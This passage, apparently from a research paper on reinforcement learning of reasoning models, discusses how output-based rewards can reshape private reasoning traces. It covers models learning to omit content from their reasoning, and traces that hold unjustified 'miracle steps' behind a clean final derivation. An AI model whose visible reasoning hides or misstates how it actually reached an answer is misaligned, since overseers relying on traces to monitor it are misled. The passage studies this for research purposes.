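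The output term of the gradient can also change traces, because the same weights produce both the traces and the outputs. A model that learns to leave certain things out of its outputs may also start leaving them out of its reasoning, even when that earns no extra reward.

A trainer who wants sound mathematics and a readable trace could ask for a full worked solution in the output and grade only that. Mang and colleagues did something close to this, since their model wrote one continuous solution with no separate trace. For a model that reasons privately first, such a reward would act on the private reasoning only through $V(z)$, so the trace could still contain miracle steps if the model can write a proper derivation afterwards.
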